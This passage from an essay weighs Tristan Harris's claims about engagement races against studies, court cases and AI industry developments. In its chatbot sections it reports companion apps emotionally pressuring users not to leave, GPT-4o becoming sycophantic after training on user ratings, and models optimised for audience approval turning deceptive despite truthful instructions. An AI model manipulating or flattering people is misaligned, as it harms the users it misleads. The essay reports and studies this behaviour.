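Gauthier and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both turning the ranking on and turning it off. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions on several issues became more conservative. People who moved the other way did not show the opposite changes. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists,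 whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. This could explain why switching the ranking off in 2020 had so little effect.

This differs somewhat from the effect Harris predicted. Neither switch significantly changed how much people disliked the other party, and a race for attention doesn't imply that opinions should move to the right. Ranking can evidently influence people, but the direction here may have depended on who was posting on X and how the company had tuned its system.

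The best evidence for his account of polarization comes from an experiment that reordered posts after X had ranked them. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, gave 1,256 users of X a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model found posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers estimated that Americans' feelings had taken about three years to shift that far. Together with the audit by Milli and colleagues, this suggests a plausible path from engagement-based ranking to hostility, although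 no single experiment has tested the whole path.

Harris's best-known claim about YouTube has less support. In 2019 he said that videos range from calm, factual broadcasting to "crazytown", and that a company wanting people to watch for longer would always steer them towards crazytown. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen et al., 2023) is based on the recorded browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from people who already subscribed to them or to similar channels, or who had followed a link from elsewhere. Recommendations rarely led anyone there from ordinary videos.

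YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019, partly because of critics like Harris, so a study from 2020 can't rule out harm from the earlier system. But *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) looked at the browsing of about 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019 and also found no sign that recommendations were systematically driving people to the far right. Some viewers may well have gone down the path Harris described, but he was wrong to say "always".

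### What the courts have decided

These experiments studied adults, but the court cases involving the companies concern children and design features that Harris has criticized for a decade.

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, who had used YouTube from the age of six. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that ten of the twelve jurors agreed that the companies knew their platforms were likely to be dangerous to minors and failed to warn them. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70 percent of the responsibility.

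The jurors had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm to one person, whose medical records also described abuse at home. They did not decide whether social media causes depression in teenagers. American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the jurors had to ignore the content of everything she had watched and read. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that this treats editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and that experts dispute the premise that social media is addictive. The first objection has some force, because an endless feed would not hook anyone if nobody liked the videos in it.

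Nor did the jury rule on whether competition was to blame, but some of the evidence bears on it. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that, according to an internal Meta memo, Instagram was four times as likely as competing apps to keep 11-year-olds returning. Meta was clearly comparing itself with its rivals, but a company that far ahead doesn't seem to have been pushed along by them. Zuckerberg asked the jury why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. One answer is that people sometimes use a product they would pay to get rid of, like the students who used TikTok.

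The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed the following month, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). In New Mexico, another jury had found that Meta misled consumers about how safe its platforms were for children, a finding more about honesty than addictive design. KQED reports that the judge there ordered Meta to pay $942 million and change its products for young users in the state.

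Other cases ended before any verdict. A Kentucky school district, whose lawsuit was meant to be a test case for about 1,200 similar ones, settled with four companies for about $27 million, according to the Miami Herald's *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit*. In August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. A settlement does not establish what Instagram does to teenagers, but it does add a $17 billion cost to Meta's accounts, and Harris's argument assumed that the harm would not appear in a company's accounts.

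PBS reported that Meta also agreed to limit push notifications and set a hard daily cap on children's time on Instagram and Facebook. Ichihashi and Kim found that a similar measure, which they call a digital curfew, can make platforms less addictive by leaving less attention for them to pursue. But their curfew limits a consumer's total time across all platforms, while this cap binds only Meta. A child who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, and Harris said a company that held back alone would lose users to competitors in this way.

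## Are AI companies caught in the same race?

"The AI Dilemma" drew critics as quickly as *The Social Dilemma* had, and at first they objected mostly to its tone. Steven Levy, a WIRED editor who heard the talk, wrote about it in March 2023 in "How to Start an AI Panic". He agreed that companies should be thoughtful about releasing AI, but found it "hard to think clearly if it's presented as the apocalypse", as Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes him. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the Techdirt piece, calls Harris's work "Panic-as-a-Business". The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* puts Harris among the "science populists", a neuroscientist's label for people who build alarming stories out of scraps of science.

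Harris thinks rivals will agree to stop only once they are afraid enough. That gives him a reason to frighten people, so his figures need checking, though the race he describes may still be real.

### The survey of AI researchers

Harris and Raskin asked people to imagine boarding a plane after half the engineers who built it had put the chance of a fatal crash at 10 percent. They took the figure from a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Weiss-Blatt calls the claim false in her Techdirt article *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. She points out that only 162 people answered the question about humans losing control of AI, and that only 81 of them put the chance of extinction, or something similarly permanent, at 10 percent or more. The Daily Beast reported that when the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on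 the small number of answers, he replied, "Don't trust one survey." Weeks later he, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari used the plane comparison in The New York Times.

But 81 is half of 162. The Daily Beast treats the low number of answers as if the other respondents had skipped the question, when most of them never saw it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the survey shows most questions to a random subset of respondents so that it can ask more questions. A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is wide but not wide enough to reduce half to a small minority. A more general question, about "extremely bad" long-run effects, went to far more people. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 48 percent gave such effects at least a 10 percent chance, while 25 percent gave them no chance.

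AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that the answer depended on how the question was worded.

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Gave it 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to control AI causing extinction or similar | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similar | 1,321 | 47% |
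| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2,704 | 38% |

So "half" is right for one wording of the question and too high for the other three. Only 15 percent of those invited took part, and Weiss-Blatt suspects bias because AI Impacts gets its money from organizations that worry about extinction. But the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median answer as everyone else, 5 percent.

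There are reasons to doubt these estimates. Researchers asked about the chance that AI advances would cause extinction gave a median of 5 percent, while those asked about extinction from a failure to control AI gave 10 percent. Yet a failure to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be the more likely of the two. When another team put a similar question to people with a record of accurate forecasting, their median was 0.38 percent by 2100. Aircraft engineers can base an estimate on test flights and past crashes, but AI researchers had no comparable evidence about machines that outperform people at everything.

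Harris doesn't cite another result from the survey that bears more directly on his argument. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and told them to assume that any change would affect every project equally, so nobody would fall behind by slowing down. Only 35 percent chose slower progress, while 38 percent chose faster. If most researchers had felt trapped in a race they wanted to leave, many more should have chosen slower. The researchers Harris cited for support did not agree on his remedy in 2023, though their views may have changed since then, as the employees' statement of July 2026 suggests.

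Two months after the talk, its speakers answered objections in an episode of their podcast, Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023). The survey wasn't among the five misconceptions they discussed, but they did address the claim that companies can make AI safe only by releasing it quickly and learning from what happens. They replied that testing a system on real people differs from building it into basic social infrastructure before it is ready.

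### Two forecasts with dates

Raskin made two predictions for specific years in the talk. One was that "2024 will be the last human election". He said people would still stand for office, but as figureheads, and that "whoever has the greater compute power will win", because AI would write the messages, test them on the whole population and build long relationships with voters to win them over. *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, published in the politics and technology newsletter The Connector, called this "off the wall".

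Read literally, the forecast is about elections after 2024, and the next presidential one is in 2028. Evidence from 2024 can only show whether politics was moving in that direction, and there was little sign that it was. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* found that about half of the cases it examined weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The most notorious fake was a phone call in which a cloned voice of Joe Biden told up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire not to vote. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the call took 20 minutes and one dollar to make, and that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had not driven the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and hurricane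 relief. The Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

Experiments give Raskin more support. Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the presidential candidates. The chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the effect researchers usually find for campaign advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were closer to ten points.

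Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive. Making it bigger or giving it personal information about the listener had less effect. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

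Raskin was therefore right that chatbots can change political opinions, and his imaginary AlphaPersuade now looks less fanciful. He has been wrong about compute so far, because a campaign can get much of the effect with a modest model and the right training. But the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot at a researcher's request. A campaign would have to get voters to talk to one without that request, which is harder than writing the messages.

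Raskin's other prediction was that 2023 would be "the year that all content-based verification breaks", meaning that nobody could rely on a voice or a face to prove who somebody was. The technology did become good enough to fool people. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with colleagues who were all fakes. But some banks still accepted voiceprints in July 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had defeated them and that their continued use terrified him. Verification therefore hadn't broken in the sense Raskin described, although the banks probably should have listened to him. Nate Persily, a law professor who appears in Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI and democracy*, worries more about the reverse problem, politicians who dismiss true evidence as fake.

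### Do chatbots compete for attachment?

The idea of a race to intimacy combines the claim that close relationships with chatbots harm people with the claim that competition pushes companies to encourage those relationships. The two claims need separate evidence.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports the largest trial on the first claim. Fang and colleagues assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Some typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and some to a more engaging one. The researchers also gave people personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

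That is weak evidence for Harris's theory, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot, and lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so it can't show what happens to people without one. The researchers did randomize the chatbot's voice and the type of conversation, and those results fit Harris's theory badly. The engaging voice did no more harm than the neutral one, and personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but, if anything, less dependent than open-ended ones. Most people averaged only about five minutes a day, which is far from Harris's example of a 13-year-old who talks to a chatbot after her friends have gone to bed.

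*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) has better evidence on what companies do. It covers 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. In about two in five, the chatbot responded with pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then reproduced these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as when the chatbot simply let them go. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

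This resembles autoplay but is more personal. It also has a drawback that autoplay doesn't seem to have, because people who noticed the pressure said they were more likely to give up the app and to speak badly of it. One of the six apps, a wellbeing service called Flourish, never used the tactic. A company can evidently sell a companion app that lets users leave without pressure, though we can't tell from the study whether Flourish lost users by it.

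OpenAI ran into a similar problem without intending to. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with them instead of being accurate or helpful. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Harris says that outrage in feeds also arose without anyone having to decide to promote it.

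The episode is also evidence about the race to deploy. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements and the feedback from trial users were positive. Harris and Raskin had argued that companies release models without knowing how they will behave. Weiss-Blatt warns against repeating one popular example, Google's story of a model that taught itself Bengali, because the model's training data turned out to include Bengali. That objection doesn't apply to Raskin's Persian example, because he said at the time that the model had seen many languages in training.

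OpenAI's quick retreat shows that embarrassment works on chatbot makers too. A more worrying episode came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter users less. So many people protested losing a model they had grown attached to that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Any competitor could see that this attachment was worth money.

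### Who pays

Harris blames much of what went wrong with social media on advertising, but chatbots started out earning money from subscriptions. A company that sells ads earns more from each extra minute people spend on its feed, while one that charges a flat monthly fee for a chatbot earns nothing extra and has to pay for the computing power each answer uses. In January 2025 Altman complained that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscriptions because people used them so heavily. Flat-fee pricing is close to the case in which Ichihashi and Kim's model predicts no addictiveness.

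AI companies still need subscribers to renew each month, though, and attachment helps ensure that they do. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. In a question-and-answer episode from the Center for Humane Technology, Raskin calls it a pet peeve that people reduce the companies' motives to profit, and Harris adds that social media companies also wanted to dominate the market for attention. A company that wants the most users will try to keep them even when it loses money on them. This makes Harris's theory harder to refute, because it can then explain why a company chases engagement whether or not doing so is profitable.

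Meta began using people's conversations with its chatbot to choose their advertisements in December 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free and cheapest plans of ChatGPT in the United States. It promised that the advertisements would not influence answers and that it would not optimize for time spent. Anthropic responded with Super Bowl commercials promising to keep advertisements out of its chatbot, Claude. Competition therefore pushed at least one company to advertise its restraint, which Harris's model hardly allows for. The promise was also easy for Anthropic to make, since about 80 percent of its revenue in 2025 came from businesses.

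Business customers weaken the race to intimacy. An insurance company that buys a model to process claims doesn't need it to make its staff feel loved. But some businesses buy AI to win over other people. To study the effects of this, El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts, rewarding whatever an audience simulated by a language model liked best.

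| Task | Gain with the audience | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

The models did this although their instructions told them to stay truthful. The increases are relative, so the last figure could start from a low base, and no real customers or voters took part. Still, the experiment isolates how competing for an audience changes behaviour without anyone asking for the change, which is the step in Harris's argument that is hardest to observe in a company. It also shows that the harm would fall on the people deceived by the advertisement, while the business gains sales.

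Character.AI, which offered AI companions to the public, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion, as Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) reported. It had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform. Raskin had said that whichever chatbot gets the primary intimate relationship wins, but Character.AI went bankrupt despite having many devoted users.

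One explanation for the bankruptcy is that lawsuits made Character.AI pay for the harm, as they did with Meta. Another is that the company lost business by holding back, as Harris would expect. In November 2025 it had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, giving up some of its keenest users while other companies kept theirs. We can't tell from the bankruptcy alone which mattered more.

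### Can one company slow down?

By its own account, Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, the race to deploy began without Anthropic, and Claude went on sale the following March. Holding back alone changed very little for the public, as one would expect from Harris's argument. Anthropic is now one of the leading developers, so it was able to withstand a delay of some months, at least at that stage. A company that stopped improving its models for two years would be taking a much bigger risk.

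The more recent attempts are collective. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

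Those commitments don't require anyone to slow down, so they help Harris's argument only indirectly. A company that would hold back if its rivals did needs some way of knowing what they are doing, and an auditor with enough access could provide it. But a company that only wants to look responsible can sign the same document. Because the accord is voluntary, its first real test will come when an auditor finds something that would delay a profitable release.

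Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that nobody pass a limit without showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Harris had guessed that men like them might prefer a catastrophe of their own making to one caused by a rival. Their statement contradicts his guess, though they sacrifice nothing until a limit restricts their work.

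Such an agreement needs a measure that all the companies accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight, and better models have lower perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected the measure to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This can make a model much better at its work without making it better at predicting text, so companies would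 compete in other ways if perplexity were limited. Counting the computing power used in training has a similar weakness, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed less than outsiders had estimated.

Companies trapped in a race ask for a common rule, which companies that profit from the race usually oppose. By that test, OpenAI and Anthropic are acting more like the trapped companies Harris describes than Meta ever did over children's feeds. They may have other motives, such as heading off stricter laws. But a limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities would restrict the leading companies first and give those behind them time to catch up, and none of the six companies that agreed to hire auditors is Chinese.
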